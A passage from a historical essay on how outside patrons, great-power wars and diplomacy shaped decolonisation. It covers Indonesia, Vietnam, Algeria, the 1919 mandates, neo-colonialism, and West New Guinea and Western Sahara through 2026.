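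The Republic's representatives had meanwhile been lobbying the Americans directly. *The inside story* (Merrill, 2024) recounts that in December Sumitro Djojohadikusumo, one of its delegates in the United States, wrote to Secretary of State George Marshall that the Netherlands was using American aid for its military operations. A few days after the attack, the agency that ran Marshall aid stopped new grants for Indonesia but continued aid to the Netherlands. *Marshall Aid Halted*, a newspaper report of the time, says that the Indies had already received allocations of $61.8 million and that the Dutch could go on buying the same goods if they paid in dollars. Indonesia's full allocation was $64 million, so the suspension withheld little more than $2 million.

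Historians disagree about whether American money forced the Dutch out. A common account, repeated by the United States-Indonesia Society, is that the United States settled the matter by threatening to withhold Marshall aid from the Netherlands itself. McMahon gives a more careful account in *Colonialism and Cold War* (1981), arguing that the American government favoured the Dutch for the sake of Europe, turned against them when their war began to harm its interests in Asia, and then put decisive pressure on them. Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, answers that neither the offer of Marshall aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in December 1948 stopped the Dutch from launching their two offensives.

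Van der Eng's evidence shows that the aid did not deter the attacks. But the Dutch changed course the following spring, when the threats had become more serious. In February 1949 Senator Owen Brewster proposed ending Marshall aid to the Netherlands while it defied the Security Council. In early March the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, took an American warning about military aid as pressure to obey the Council, according to a US State Department telegram. That month the department also welcomed Stikker's informal proposals for returning the Republican government to Yogyakarta, in *The Department of State to the Netherlands Embassy* (1949).

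Acheson was blunter on 31 March. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949), he told Stikker that the US government opposed Brewster's amendment, but that American anger over Indonesia was putting aid to the Netherlands in grave danger. Without a settlement there was "no chance whatever" that Congress would pay for Dutch military supplies. Stikker replied that the Dutch government might have to reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty, the new defence pact between western Europe and North America. He probably did not mean the threat very seriously, because as the meeting ended he asked whether to give his speech after the signing in English or Dutch. He signed four days later. In May the Dutch agreed to let the Republican government return to Yogyakarta, and it was back there by July.

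Van der Eng gives more weight to Hans Hirschfeld, the official who managed Marshall aid for the Dutch government. In early 1949 Hirschfeld argued that the Netherlands no longer needed to rule Indonesia to protect its investments there. An independent Indonesia could guarantee Dutch property and let companies send their profits home, and the Dutch would not have to pay for its recovery. For this reason van der Eng calls Marshall aid a catalyst rather than an instrument of coercion.

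This explains why the Dutch thought they could safely leave, but Hirschfeld's argument depended on conditions that the Indonesians and Americans had created. If the Dutch army had quickly restored order and no allied government had objected, political control would have remained the safer way to protect Dutch property. But guerrillas were attacking plantations and convoys across Java, and on 1 March they held much of Yogyakarta for several hours. The Dutch had not lost the war and could probably have fought on for some time. American pressure best explains why they stopped when they did, although it would have had little effect if the Republic had collapsed in December.

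The United States helped less over money. At a conference in The Hague that autumn, the Dutch asked the new state to take over debts of 6.5 billion guilders. According to Inside Indonesia's *Hey Holland, you're welcome*, the colony had owed 2.1 billion of this in 1942. The rest was compensation for Dutch losses during the war of independence, including the cost of the two offensives. The Indonesian delegations asked the Dutch to cancel 2 billion guilders, as they would need to borrow another 4 billion to put the country's finances in order. Merle Cochran, the American mediator, suggested a total of 3.3 billion. The Dutch refused to discuss this figure and told Cochran they had considered resigning, according to a note to Critchley (1949), in *Critchley to Department of External Affairs*.

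Cochran eventually persuaded the Dutch to drop about 2 billion guilders of their claim, as Histori Bersama's *The Indonesian Injection* recounts. That left Indonesia owing roughly 4.5 billion guilders, or about $1.2 billion. De Groene Amsterdammer's *The Price of Independence* (2020) argues that the Netherlands gained more from the whole settlement than it received in Marshall aid. The Dutch transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949 but kept western New Guinea. Cochran mainly wanted a stable, anti-communist Indonesia on good terms with the West, and that aim was compatible with making Indonesians pay for part of the war against them.

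### Vietnam, where each side had a patron

The Viet Minh fought France for three years before it had a patron. After full-scale war broke out in December 1946, it bought weapons in Thailand, captured others from the French and made some in jungle workshops. By the end of 1949 it controlled much of the countryside and the French had been unable to destroy it, but it could not drive them from their main garrisons. The change after 1949 therefore gives some idea of what outside help added.

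Mao Zedong's communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and their troops reached the Vietnamese border that December. China recognised Ho Chi Minh's government in January 1950, and the Soviet Union did so less than two weeks later. Stalin left Mao to provide most of the help to Ho's government. Mao wanted a friendly neighbour and no hostile army on his southern border, and he also believed that Chinese revolutionaries had a duty to help others in Asia.

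Between April and September 1950 China sent the Viet Minh about 14,000 rifles and pistols, 1,700 machine guns and recoilless rifles, and 60 pieces of artillery. It also trained and equipped whole Vietnamese regiments in China. In August General Wei Guoqing arrived with some 80 advisers and their staff. In September and October the Viet Minh took the main French posts along the border, following a plan that another Chinese general, Chen Geng, had helped draw up. They also destroyed the columns sent to relieve or evacuate the garrisons. France lost several thousand men, and China could now send heavy supplies by road.

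By then France had a patron too. In 1949 France had set up a Vietnamese state under the former emperor, Bao Dai, as an alternative to Ho's. The United States recognised this state in February 1950 and agreed in May to send aid, a month before the Korean War began. Fraser explains that the Americans supported France in Vietnam to keep it committed to containing the Soviet Union in Europe. They paid about a third of the war's cost in 1952 and nearly four-fifths in 1954. When Vo Nguyen Giap, the Viet Minh commander, attacked the French in the Red River delta in 1951, French artillery and American-supplied aircraft drove his forces back with heavy losses. Chinese weapons were evidently not enough for the Viet Minh to beat an American-backed army on open ground.

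France came to depend on American money at least as much as the Netherlands had, but this did not help the Viet Minh. The Americans wanted France to give Bao Dai's state real independence because they thought few Vietnamese would fight for a colony. French ministers could answer that France had no reason to keep fighting for a country it was about to leave. If the United States had cut off its money to punish France, the French would probably have withdrawn, which the Americans were paying to prevent.

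In November 1953 French paratroops occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near the border with Laos. Their commander hoped to block Giap's way into Laos and to draw him into a battle that French firepower would win. China sent Giap more howitzers, anti-aircraft guns, trucks and ammunition. Many of the howitzers were American ones that Chinese communists had captured in their civil war or in Korea. More than 200,000 Vietnamese porters carried supplies, and soldiers dragged the guns into the hills by hand.

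Giap first planned a quick mass assault for January 1954, which his Chinese advisers had favoured, but he called it off at the last moment and prepared for a siege. Vietnamese accounts credit him with this decision, while some Chinese accounts give Wei a larger share. The siege began on 13 March. Within two weeks artillery had closed the airstrip on which the garrison relied, and the French surrendered on 7 May.

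Only American intervention might have saved the garrison. According to Fraser, Eisenhower's government discussed it and briefly considered nuclear weapons, but was reluctant to fight another war on the Asian mainland after Korea. Eisenhower would not act without Congress and his allies, and Britain refused to join. Both patrons supplied weapons, but neither wanted to fight in Vietnam. This favoured the Viet Minh, which had the stronger force at Dien Bien Phu.

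A conference in Geneva began discussing Indochina the day after the surrender. In June Pierre Mendès France became French prime minister after promising to resign if he could not get a settlement by 20 July. The Viet Minh wanted a dividing line well to the south, but China and the Soviet Union pressed it to compromise. In early July Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned Ho that asking for too much could bring the Americans into the war. The agreement divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel and promised national elections in 1956, which never took place. The Viet Minh had to withdraw from large areas south of the line.

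Without China, the Viet Minh would probably have lasted for years but could hardly have taken Dien Bien Phu. Fraser attributes Vietnam's partition to a growing belief that the West could not decisively beat China, or insurgents it supported, in countries on its border. That belief helps to explain why France settled, but the Viet Minh's acceptance of half the country had much more to do with China's wish to avoid another war with the United States.

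### Algeria and the diplomacy of the National Liberation Front

The National Liberation Front began its war against France on 1 November 1954, less than six months after Dien Bien Phu. Algeria was a harder case than Vietnam because it had nearly a million settlers of European descent. French law also treated it as part of France, so French governments could claim that the war was an internal matter. By the end of 1956, France had about 400,000 troops there. One of the aims in the Front's founding proclamation was to make Algeria an international question.

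The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002) that this was the most important part of the Front's strategy and that it worked. In his account, the Front lost most of its battles inside Algeria but won votes, money and recognition abroad, until the harm to France's standing among its allies and at the United Nations outweighed the value of holding Algeria.

The Front's campaign at the United Nations relied on countries that had recently been colonies. Its representatives attended the April 1955 conference of 29 Asian and African governments at Bandung, in Indonesia. As Klose explains, the bloc that came out of the meeting was most effective at the United Nations. That September the General Assembly voted 28 to 27 to discuss Algeria, and the French delegation walked out. In December 1958, a resolution recognising the Algerians' right to independence fell one vote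 short of the required two-thirds, with the United States abstaining. Two years later, after many new African members had joined, the Assembly recognised Algeria's right to self-determination by 63 votes to 8.

The Front also planned some of its actions in Algeria for this audience. In January 1957 it called a week-long strike in Algiers to coincide with a debate in New York. French paratroopers broke the strike and, over the following months, systematically used torture to break up the Front's network in the city. The army won what became known as the Battle of Algiers, but reports of its methods damaged France's standing abroad and divided opinion at home. The Front's office in New York made good use of these reports.

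Tunisia and Morocco, which both became independent in March 1956, gave the Front camps, offices and a place to train its army. Neither government could easily have refused, because the cause was very popular with its own people. The Tunisian president, Habib Bourguiba, was friendly to the West and could warn Washington, with some justification, that a long war in Algeria would turn North Africans towards Egypt or the Soviet Union.

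Their help did little for the guerrillas inside Algeria. In 1957 France built an electrified barrier along the Tunisian border, with minefields, artillery and constant patrols, and the Front lost thousands of men trying to cross it the following spring. Few weapons got through afterwards. In 1959 a French offensive under General Maurice Challe broke up most of the larger guerrilla units. But the French could not destroy the Front's army across the borders without invading Tunisia or Morocco.

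Connelly's best evidence comes from 1958. On 8 February French aircraft, some of them American-made, bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef and killed about 70 people, including schoolchildren. Tunisia complained to the Security Council, and the United States and Britain offered to mediate. France could not easily refuse, because the month before it had obtained $655 million in credits from the United States, the International Monetary Fund and a European payments body. Its prime minister, Félix Gaillard, accepted the mediators' proposals, and parliament brought him down in April for giving in to foreign pressure. In May settlers and officers in Algiers rebelled because they feared the next government would negotiate, and on 1 June Charles de Gaulle returned to power.

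Outside pressure had therefore helped to bring down the Fourth Republic, the French system of government since 1946. At first this did not help the Front. De Gaulle had the army's support, and Challe's offensive followed.

In September 1958 the Front set up a provisional government in Cairo. Most Arab states and China soon recognised it, and China sent money and arms. The Soviet Union hoped to draw de Gaulle away from the Americans, so it withheld even partial recognition until 1960. The Front let American officials know that it would turn to the communist powers if the West would not help. The United States never openly backed the Front, but it feared losing North Africa and became less willing to defend France at the United Nations. On 16 September 1959 de Gaulle offered Algerians a choice about their future, including independence. Connelly points out that this was about two weeks after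 talks with Eisenhower in Paris and just as a new session of the General Assembly was opening.

Other historians reply that French politics decided the matter. De Gaulle devalued the franc in December 1958 and French finances recovered quickly, so France depended much less on American credit when he conceded self-determination than it had when Gaillard fell. He had his own reasons to leave Algeria, because the costly war there got in the way of his aims of nuclear weapons, a modern army and the leadership of western Europe. In January 1961 about three-quarters of voters approved self-determination in a referendum. When four retired generals seized Algiers that April to keep Algeria French, most conscripts refused to follow them, and the revolt collapsed within days.

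Comparing Gaillard with de Gaulle weakens a simple version of Connelly's argument. Gaillard faced stronger financial pressure, but parliament voted him out when he gave way. De Gaulle faced less pressure but was able to give way because he could control the army and win a referendum. French politics therefore better explains the date of Algerian independence.

Diplomacy better explains why de Gaulle handed Algeria to the Front. He preferred to deal with more moderate Algerians and tried to find some. But by 1960 the Front had a government that many states recognised, an army he couldn't reach and a large following at home. In December 1960 great crowds waved its flag in Algiers and other cities, although the guerrillas were by then very weak. The Front held out through two years of talks, and France eventually dropped its demand to keep the Sahara, where French companies had found oil. The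 two sides signed an agreement at Evian in March 1962, and Algeria became independent in July.

### When a patron could help

The patrons all had their own reasons for helping. The United States wanted an anti-communist Indonesia and a Dutch army free to help defend Europe. China wanted a secure border, and Bourguiba had to satisfy Tunisian opinion. These interests made their help more reliable than sympathy alone would have. The Hungarians had found in 1956 that sympathy did not guarantee help. But the patrons' interests also limited what they would do, which is why the Indonesians took on so much Dutch debt and the Viet Minh left the south.

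Outside pressure worked best when the colonial power depended on a state that wanted it to leave. The Netherlands needed American aid, and by 1949 the United States wanted a settlement in Indonesia. France also needed American money in Vietnam, but the United States was paying it to stay, so the Viet Minh had to win on the battlefield with Chinese help. During the Algerian war, France depended on the United States for credit only for a time, and American governments never pressed it as hard as they had pressed the Dutch.

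Colonised peoples also needed an organisation that could use outside help. The Republic of Indonesia had delegates at the United Nations and an army that could put down an uprising. The Viet Minh had enough soldiers to use Chinese artillery and enough porters to keep them supplied. Algeria's National Liberation Front could run an army in one country, a government in another and an office in New York. Such an organisation also attracted patrons, who had little to gain from helping people who could not hold out for long.

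When rebels in Madagascar rose against French rule in March 1947, France badly needed American money, but nobody used that dependence to help them. France began to receive Marshall aid the following year. The rebels had few firearms. France banned the main nationalist party and tried the island's members of the French parliament, although their part in the rising was doubtful. Neither superpower took up the rebels' cause, and the army crushed the rising within two years, with tens of thousands of deaths. The United States could have threatened France as it later threatened the Netherlands, but it had no strong interest in the island, and the Malagasy had no government for it to recognise.

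The effect of patrons is harder to separate from that of the Second World War in Indonesia and Vietnam. The Indonesian Republic and the Viet Minh both took power in the vacuum left by Japan's defeat in 1945, and the war had made the Netherlands and France dependent on American money. Algeria is better evidence that patrons mattered independently of the war. France had crushed the 1945 rising there and rebuilt its army by 1954, so the Front began its war after the opportunity created by the world war had passed.

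## The case that wars and patrons preserved or replaced empires

The United States pressed the Dutch to leave Indonesia in 1949, and the next year it began paying for France's war in Indochina. Historians who doubt that outside powers freed the colonies can point to many such contradictions. In their view, the winners of a great-power war take the losers' colonies, and patrons support the ruler or the subjects according to their own needs. An empire that ends this way may only have passed to another power, or may continue as influence over a government that is independent in name.

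### The mandates and the petitioners of 1919

In February 1918 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that no international conference should hand peoples about "from one sovereignty to another". He was thinking mainly of Europe. In his Fourteen Points, a month earlier, he had promised colonial peoples only that their interests would count equally with the claims of the governments that wanted to rule them. But news agencies and American propaganda carried his speeches around the world. In *The Wilsonian Moment* (2007), the historian Erez Manela shows how Egyptians, Indians, Koreans and Chinese applied his words to themselves and tried to put their cases to the peace conference in Paris.

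Britain deported the Egyptian leader Saad Zaghlul to Malta in March 1919, which set off a national uprising. It let him go on to the Paris peace conference in April, but the United States recognised the British protectorate over Egypt just as he arrived. The Indian National Congress chose Bal Gangadhar Tilak as a delegate, but Britain refused to let him travel to Paris. Koreans held huge demonstrations against Japanese rule from 1 March, but their envoy got no hearing in Paris. The future Ho Chi Minh, then an unknown émigré, asked for civil liberties and some representation for the Vietnamese and received a polite acknowledgement.

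The conference meanwhile shared out the German colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire, mostly among the states whose armies already held them. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa wanted to annex their conquests, but Wilson objected. The compromise was a system of mandates, under which each new ruler, or mandatory power, held its territory in trust for the League of Nations. The League's Covenant provisionally recognised the former Ottoman lands as nations that needed only advice. Britain took Iraq and Palestine on these terms, and France took Syria and Lebanon. In most of German Africa, the mandatory powers governed directly but promised equal trading rights to other League members. Those that held South West Africa and the Pacific islands could treat them as part of their own territory.

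The Covenant also said that the wishes of the Arab peoples should be a principal consideration in choosing who would advise them. Wilson sent two Americans, Henry King and Charles Crane, to ask them what they wanted. The two men toured Syria and Palestine in the summer of 1919 and reported that most people wanted independence or, failing that, American supervision, and strongly opposed France. The American government withheld the report from publication until 1922. By then a French army had defeated the Syrians outside Damascus and taken the city.

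Mandatory powers had to report every year to a commission in Geneva, which could question their officials and read petitions from the inhabitants but could not inspect a territory or remove the power ruling it. In 1922 South African aircraft bombed the Bondelswarts, a small people in South West Africa who had resisted a tax on dogs, and about a hundred of them died. The commission criticised South Africa, which went on ruling the territory until 1990.

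The events of 1919 closely fit the sceptical view, at least for the next twenty years. Manela writes that disappointment with Wilson turned many moderate petitioners into opponents of empire, and that some looked to Soviet Russia instead. Thomas agrees that the unanswered demands encouraged protest and new links between activists in different countries, but notes that British and French rule survived.

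### Italian and Japanese colonies after 1945

The victors of 1945 also held the losers' colonies but could not agree how to divide them. Italy gave up its African possessions in the peace treaty of 1947. Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union then had a year to settle the colonies' future and failed, partly because none wanted a rival to gain a base on the Mediterranean. The Soviet Union had at one point asked for western Libya.

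The question went to the General Assembly. In May 1949 Britain and Italy proposed that Britain, France and Italy should each run a part of Libya for ten years. The proposal for Italy's part fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority, and the whole plan failed. In November the Assembly decided that Libya should be independent by the start of 1952. Libya became a poor kingdom that let Britain and the United States keep bases in return for money. Thomas cites British predominance there as a case of great powers corrupting the United Nations' plans for former colonies.

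The UN General Assembly joined Eritrea to Ethiopia in a federation, although many Eritreans wanted independence. The United States supported the federation because Ethiopia was friendly and would let it keep a radio station at Asmara. Ethiopia abolished the federation in 1962, and Eritreans fought for about thirty years to win independence.

Japan's colonies became part of the contest between the new powers. The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea in August 1945 and set up rival governments, which went to war in 1950. Chinese Nationalist troops took over Taiwan without asking its inhabitants, and killed thousands of them after an uprising in 1947. The United States also took the Pacific islands that Japan had held as a mandate, and tested nuclear weapons on two of the atolls. Fraser describes the takeover of the islands as an extension of the United States' own colonial possessions.

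| Territory | Ruler that lost it | Who took over | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Ottoman Empire | Britain | 1932 |
| Syria and Lebanon | Ottoman Empire | France | 1943–1946 |
| Tanganyika | Germany | Britain | 1961 |
| South West Africa | Germany | South Africa | 1990, as Namibia |
| Marshall Islands | Germany, then Japan | Japan, then the United States | 1986 |
| Libya | Italy | Britain and France | 1951 |
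| Eritrea | Italy | Britain, then Ethiopia | 1993 |
| Korea | Japan | The United States and the Soviet Union | 1948, as two states |
| Taiwan | Japan | China | None as a separate state; the Chinese Nationalist government moved there in 1949 |

The victors of 1919 could reach a bargain because most of them wanted colonies and each could have some. Thirty years later, the main victors of the Second World War distrusted one another, and Latin American, Arab and Asian governments had enough votes to block a division. Libya benefited from that deadlock. But rivalry did great harm in Korea, where the United States and the Soviet Union both had troops and neither would leave the country to the other's allies.

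### The second colonial occupation

After defeating Japan, Britain and the United States helped the European rulers return. In September 1945 a British force under General Douglas Gracey armed French soldiers whom the Japanese had interned in Saigon, and these soldiers seized the city's public buildings from the Viet Minh. Gracey then used surrendered Japanese troops to help hold the city. Roosevelt had wanted to put Indochina under international trusteeship, but American officials had dropped the idea by the time he died.

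No enemy had removed the British from Africa, and after the war they governed it more intensively than before. The historians Anthony Low and John Lonsdale coined the phrase "second colonial occupation" in 1976 for this period in East Africa. The first occupation, which followed the conquests of the late nineteenth century, had lost momentum by the 1930s, when governors had little money and left much of the work to chiefs. After 1945 London sent out agronomists, vets and engineers, and Parliament voted £120 million for colonial development over ten years.

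The British government tried to clear millions of acres of bush in Tanganyika to grow groundnuts for cooking fat. It gave up in 1951, after losing more than £35 million. Officials in Kenya made Kikuyu villagers dig terraces to stop soil erosion, and officials in the Gold Coast cut down diseased cocoa trees, some of them still bearing fruit. State marketing boards bought export crops at fixed prices, usually below what the crops sold for abroad, and kept the surplus in London, where it supported the pound.

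The United States could have obstructed this revival, above all in the French colonies, which needed American help. *Innocent Abroad?* (Thomas, 2008) describes how American officials advised on prices, shipping and the choice of trading firms in French West Africa from 1943. A week before the Normandy landings, French West and Equatorial Africa had combined dollar holdings of less than $116,000. Yet the Americans used their influence to restore trade, and their consuls looked forward to contracts for American engineers and banks. Thomas finds that after the war the United States put no sustained pressure on any European state to leave Africa. Officials in Washington did not want to annoy their allies, feared communism, and thought Africans unready to govern themselves. Thomas argues that consuls and businessmen who reported the growth of nationalism had more influence than other historians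 allow. By 1952, however, American policy was mostly aimed at gaining an advantage in the Cold War.

American support for Portugal was more deliberate. Fraser explains that the United States backed the Portuguese colonies in southern Africa because it needed air bases in the Azores, which belonged to Portugal. The Kennedy administration voted against Portugal over Angola in 1961 but softened its position as the lease on the bases came up for renewal.

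The second occupation had the opposite effect from the one Britain intended, and it preserved British rule in the Gold Coast for a decade at most. Farmers there who were angry about their trees supported a boycott of European traders, and in February 1948 the police shot dead three former soldiers marching in Accra. Riots followed. Three years later Kwame Nkrumah's party won an election while he was in prison, and the governor released him to lead the government.

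### Louis and Robinson on American support for Britain

*The Imperialism of Decolonization* (Louis and Robinson, 1994) makes the fullest argument that an outside power kept the British Empire going. It treats the years after 1945 as a return to the Victorian preference for influence over formal rule, with the United States as the senior partner. Robinson had earlier written with Gallagher about Britain's power beyond its colonies.

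In their account, American money let Britain keep overseas commitments it could not afford alone for roughly the first decade after the war. Britain received an American loan in 1946 and then more Marshall aid than any other country. Washington had meant to open the sterling area to American trade. After the currency crisis of 1947, however, it let Britain go on restricting purchases in dollars because it had decided that a bankrupt Britain would leave gaps for the Soviet Union to fill.

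Empires had to give something up in return for American help, as Britain did in Iran. In 1951 Iran nationalised the British company that produced its oil, and two years later American and British intelligence officers helped to overthrow the prime minister responsible, Mohammad Mosaddeq. The British company then returned, but in place of its former monopoly it held 40 per cent of a consortium, and American companies received another 40 per cent.

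By the later 1950s both governments had come to think that colonial rule benefited the communists, since it gave nationalists a reason to seek Soviet help. They preferred to hand power early to friendly politicians and then rely on aid, trade and military training. Louis and Robinson therefore see the rapid withdrawal from Africa as a change of method by a Western alliance that still expected to lead.

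Other writers have emphasized different halves of this argument. An article in Times Higher Education reports it as a claim that American influence helped sustain the empire. Thomas places the two men among historians who believe that the United States, apart from Suez, indirectly and rather benevolently sped up British withdrawal. Both descriptions are accurate for part of the period, because the United States could pay for the empire in 1948 and still prefer its end by 1958.

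The Times Higher Education article rejects the assumption that the Americans entered the war to save Britain and then saved it again in the Cold War. History News Network has published a different objection, that Britain was far from dependent on the United States in the early 1950s. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, he accepted that Britain was dominant in the Middle East and could veto American decisions in south-east Asia. Britain's refusal to intervene at Dien Bien Phu the following year fits that view.

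Louis and Robinson's argument fits India poorly, because Britain left even though American money had arrived in time to pay for staying. The argument is strongest for the Middle East, where oil gave Britain and the United States a reason to stay and few British officials governed directly. Louis and Robinson also offer better evidence of what the planners wanted than of what they achieved. Aden became a Marxist state, and Nkrumah, whom British officials had cultivated as a moderate, accused the West of running Africa by other means.

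### Independence on the patron's terms

The United States kept much of its economic power over the Philippines after independence. It granted independence on 4 July 1946, as it had promised in 1934, to a country devastated by the war. A trade act passed that spring let American goods in without duty or limit for eight years, but set quotas on Philippine sugar, rope, tobacco and other exports. The peso stayed fixed at two to the dollar, and the Philippine government could not change the rate without the American president's consent. Americans also gained the same rights as Filipinos to own mines, forests and public utilities.

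That last provision contradicted the Philippine constitution, which reserved such resources largely for Filipinos. The American Congress had voted $620 million for war damage, but nobody could receive more than $500 until the Philippines accepted the trade agreement. The Philippine Congress refused to seat several elected opponents of the deal, and a constitutional amendment then barely won the three-quarters majority it needed. Voters approved it in March 1947. Three days later the two governments signed an agreement that gave the United States about two dozen military sites for 99 years.

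Nkrumah gave the general theory of such arrangements in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), published while he was president of Ghana. A neo-colonial state, he wrote, has the outward signs of sovereignty, but "its economic system and thus its political policy is directed from outside". Foreign troops might enforce this control, though he thought it usually worked through money. Poor countries sold raw materials cheaply, bought manufactured goods at high prices, and borrowed the difference from governments and banks that attached conditions. Mining companies with overlapping directors operated in many small states, none of which was strong enough to bargain with them, so he called for a united Africa.

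Nkrumah had an example in Ghana. American and British loans helped pay for a large dam on the Volta, and an American-owned smelter bought most of the dam's power at a low fixed price. The smelter used imported alumina, while Ghana's own bauxite stayed in the ground. In February 1966 soldiers and police overthrew Nkrumah while he was in Asia. American officials had known of the plotting and welcomed the result, but historians disagree about whether they did more.

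France kept closer control of its former colonies than Britain did. Most still used a currency that the French treasury guaranteed, and in return they held much of their foreign exchange in Paris. When officers in Gabon arrested President Léon M'ba in February 1964, French paratroops restored him within two days. Events like this support Nkrumah's description of neo-colonialism, although his theory explains poverty better than it explains policy. Ghana sold its cocoa to the West at prices it could not set, but Nkrumah still decided for himself to support African guerrillas, buy Soviet aircraft and publish his book on neo-colonialism.

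### West New Guinea and Western Sahara

Some peoples never got even a client state. The Netherlands kept western New Guinea in 1949 and, after ten years of neglect, began to prepare the Papuans for self-government. In 1961 the Dutch set up a partly elected council, which chose a flag and an anthem. Indonesia claimed the territory as part of the former Dutch East Indies. Sukarno bought warships and bombers from the Soviet Union and began landing soldiers in early 1962.

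President Kennedy's advisers feared that a war would drive Indonesia into the Soviet camp. The American diplomat Ellsworth Bunker drew up a settlement, Kennedy urged the Dutch to accept it, and the Dutch and Indonesian governments signed it in New York on 15 August 1962. No Papuan took part in the negotiations. The United Nations ran the territory for seven months and handed it to Indonesia in May 1963, on condition that the inhabitants could choose their future by the end of 1969. Indonesian officials then arranged the selection of just over a thousand representatives for some 800,000 people, and the representatives voted unanimously to stay with Indonesia.

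Both superpowers wanted the friendship of Indonesia, a country of nearly a hundred million people, and the Papuans had nothing comparable to offer. Their only patron was their colonial ruler, the Netherlands, which could not fight without American support. Indonesia had needed outside pressure to end Dutch rule, and it used the same kind of pressure to take away the Papuans' choice about their future.

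Western Sahara passed from Spain to its neighbours in a similar way. According to allAfrica's *Morocco*, the International Court of Justice advised on 16 October 1975 that old ties to the Moroccan sultan did not amount to sovereignty over the territory and should not affect its people's right to self-determination. Three weeks later Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians across the border. Spain agreed to hand the administration to Morocco and Mauritania. The Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, fought both countries, and Mauritania gave up in 1979.

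Algeria has backed the Polisario for half a century with money, arms and refuge, much as Morocco and Tunisia once sheltered Algeria's liberation front. About 173,000 Sahrawis still live in camps on Algerian soil. But Morocco built a fortified sand wall across the desert, kept most of the land behind it, and found stronger patrons. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in 2020 after Morocco agreed to normal relations with Israel, as Al Mayadeen English's *After 35 Years, UN Pulls the Plug on Western Sahara Mission* (2026) reports. Spain, France, Britain and Germany have since moved to support Morocco's position.

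Under a 1991 ceasefire, a United Nations mission was to organise a referendum on independence for the Sahrawis, but the two sides never agreed on who could vote. On 31 October 2025 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2797* (2025), drafted by the United States, renewed the mission for a year but took Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for talks. The resolution states that genuine autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome". It also calls for a settlement that provides for self-determination, so in law it leaves independence open.

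Eleven members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria refused to vote. The United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025) records that Algeria's delegate read out Wilson's 1918 statement that peoples should not be handed from one power to another. Denmark said that by voting in favour it was not recognising Moroccan sovereignty.

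The resolution has so far produced no settlement. The United States brought Morocco, the Polisario, Algeria and Mauritania together in Madrid and Washington in February 2026, but Perspectives Med's *Dossier saharien : Des réunions capitales à New-York* reports that their positions came no closer. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed a draft that would make the Moroccan plan the only basis for talks and remove the word "referendum" from the mission's name. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Sahara occidental : les projets rivaux de la Russie et des États-Unis bloqués* (2026) reports that eleven members supported the draft and Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission unchanged got only three of the nine votes it needed.

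The mission's mandate therefore ran out the next day, after 35 years. allAfrica's *Western Sahara* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the Sahrawis' right to self-determination. An analyst told AP that Morocco now had "a freer hand". The Polisario, which had gone back to war in 2020, declared a general mobilisation on 10 November. In December, Hassane Koné of the Institute for Security Studies wrote on allAfrica that he expected its fighters to launch raids and rocket attacks, because they are too weak to fight the Moroccan army directly. Russia's veto stopped the Council from moving further towards Morocco's position, but it did not give the Sahrawis a vote or any land.

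### What a client state can do

The Sahrawis' position shows why even a weak state is worth having. A client state has recognised borders, a vote at the United Nations and the legal right to tell foreign troops to leave. The officers who overthrew Libya's king in 1969 made Britain and the United States give up their bases there the following year. In the 1980s Ghana more than tripled the price its smelter paid for power. The Philippines recovered control of its exchange rate in 1955, and in September 1991 its Senate voted by 12 to 11 to refuse a new treaty for the American bases. A colonial governor could have done none of these things, because he took his orders from the imperial government.

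A client could also look for another patron. Fraser explains that many new states stayed out of both Cold War alliances so they could use the rivalry between them. Egypt did this more than once. Nasser turned to the Soviet Union for arms in 1955, and after Israel captured Sinai in 1967, Egypt depended on Moscow so heavily that Soviet crews manned some of its air defences. His successor, Anwar Sadat, thought the Soviet government was holding back weapons he needed to recover Sinai. In July 1972 he ordered the Soviet military advisers, perhaps 15,000 people, to leave Egypt, and they did.

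Sadat still fought Israel in October 1973 with Soviet equipment, and Moscow supplied more during the war. He then let the United States negotiate the Israeli withdrawal, ended Egypt's treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976 and made peace with Israel in 1979. Egypt had all of Sinai back by 1982, apart from a small disputed strip, and has received large sums of American military aid ever since. It now depended on the United States instead of the Soviet Union, and most Arab governments broke off relations with it over the peace. But the Egyptian government itself chose to change patrons, and it regained territory that the Soviet Union had been unable to recover.

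Egypt had the Suez Canal, the largest army in the Arab world and two superpowers competing for its friendship. Like Egypt, Hungary in 1956 had borders and a seat at the United Nations, but no rival of the Soviet Union was willing to become its patron.

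## Would the empires have ended without war or patrons?

Egypt could exchange one superpower patron for another because it was already a state. Most colonies were not, and historians disagree about whether they would have become states if no world war had weakened their rulers and no foreign government had helped them. The evidence has to come from government plans made before 1939, comparisons between colonies, and the history of other empires.

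### Plans for self-government before 1939

One answer is that outside events determined only when the empires ended. On this view, colonial subjects had already begun to make foreign rule harder to maintain. Cocoa farmers in the Gold Coast refused to sell to European firms in the 1937–38 season, and strikes and riots spread through the British Caribbean in the same years. Thomas counts interwar protests and rebellions among the forces breaking up the empires, along with the Depression's damage to trade between Europe and the colonies. Governments had also started to adjust. The Popular Front, the left-wing coalition that took office in France in 1936, wanted a welfare programme for the colonies, and British officials were rethinking what they owed to Africa. Thomas suggests that the war interrupted these reforms, and that even the Quit India movement was a return to an older pattern of protest.

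The Philippines is the best evidence for this view. In March 1934 the American Congress passed the Tydings–McDuffie Act, which provided for ten years of transition under an elected Filipino government and then independence on the following 4 July. Filipino politicians had campaigned for independence for decades, and by the 1930s some American interest groups supported it too. Sugar and dairy producers wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and trade unions wanted to stop Filipino immigration, which the act cut to fifty people a year. The transition began in November 1935. Japan then conquered the islands and American forces retook them, but independence still came on 4 July 1946, the date set under the act.

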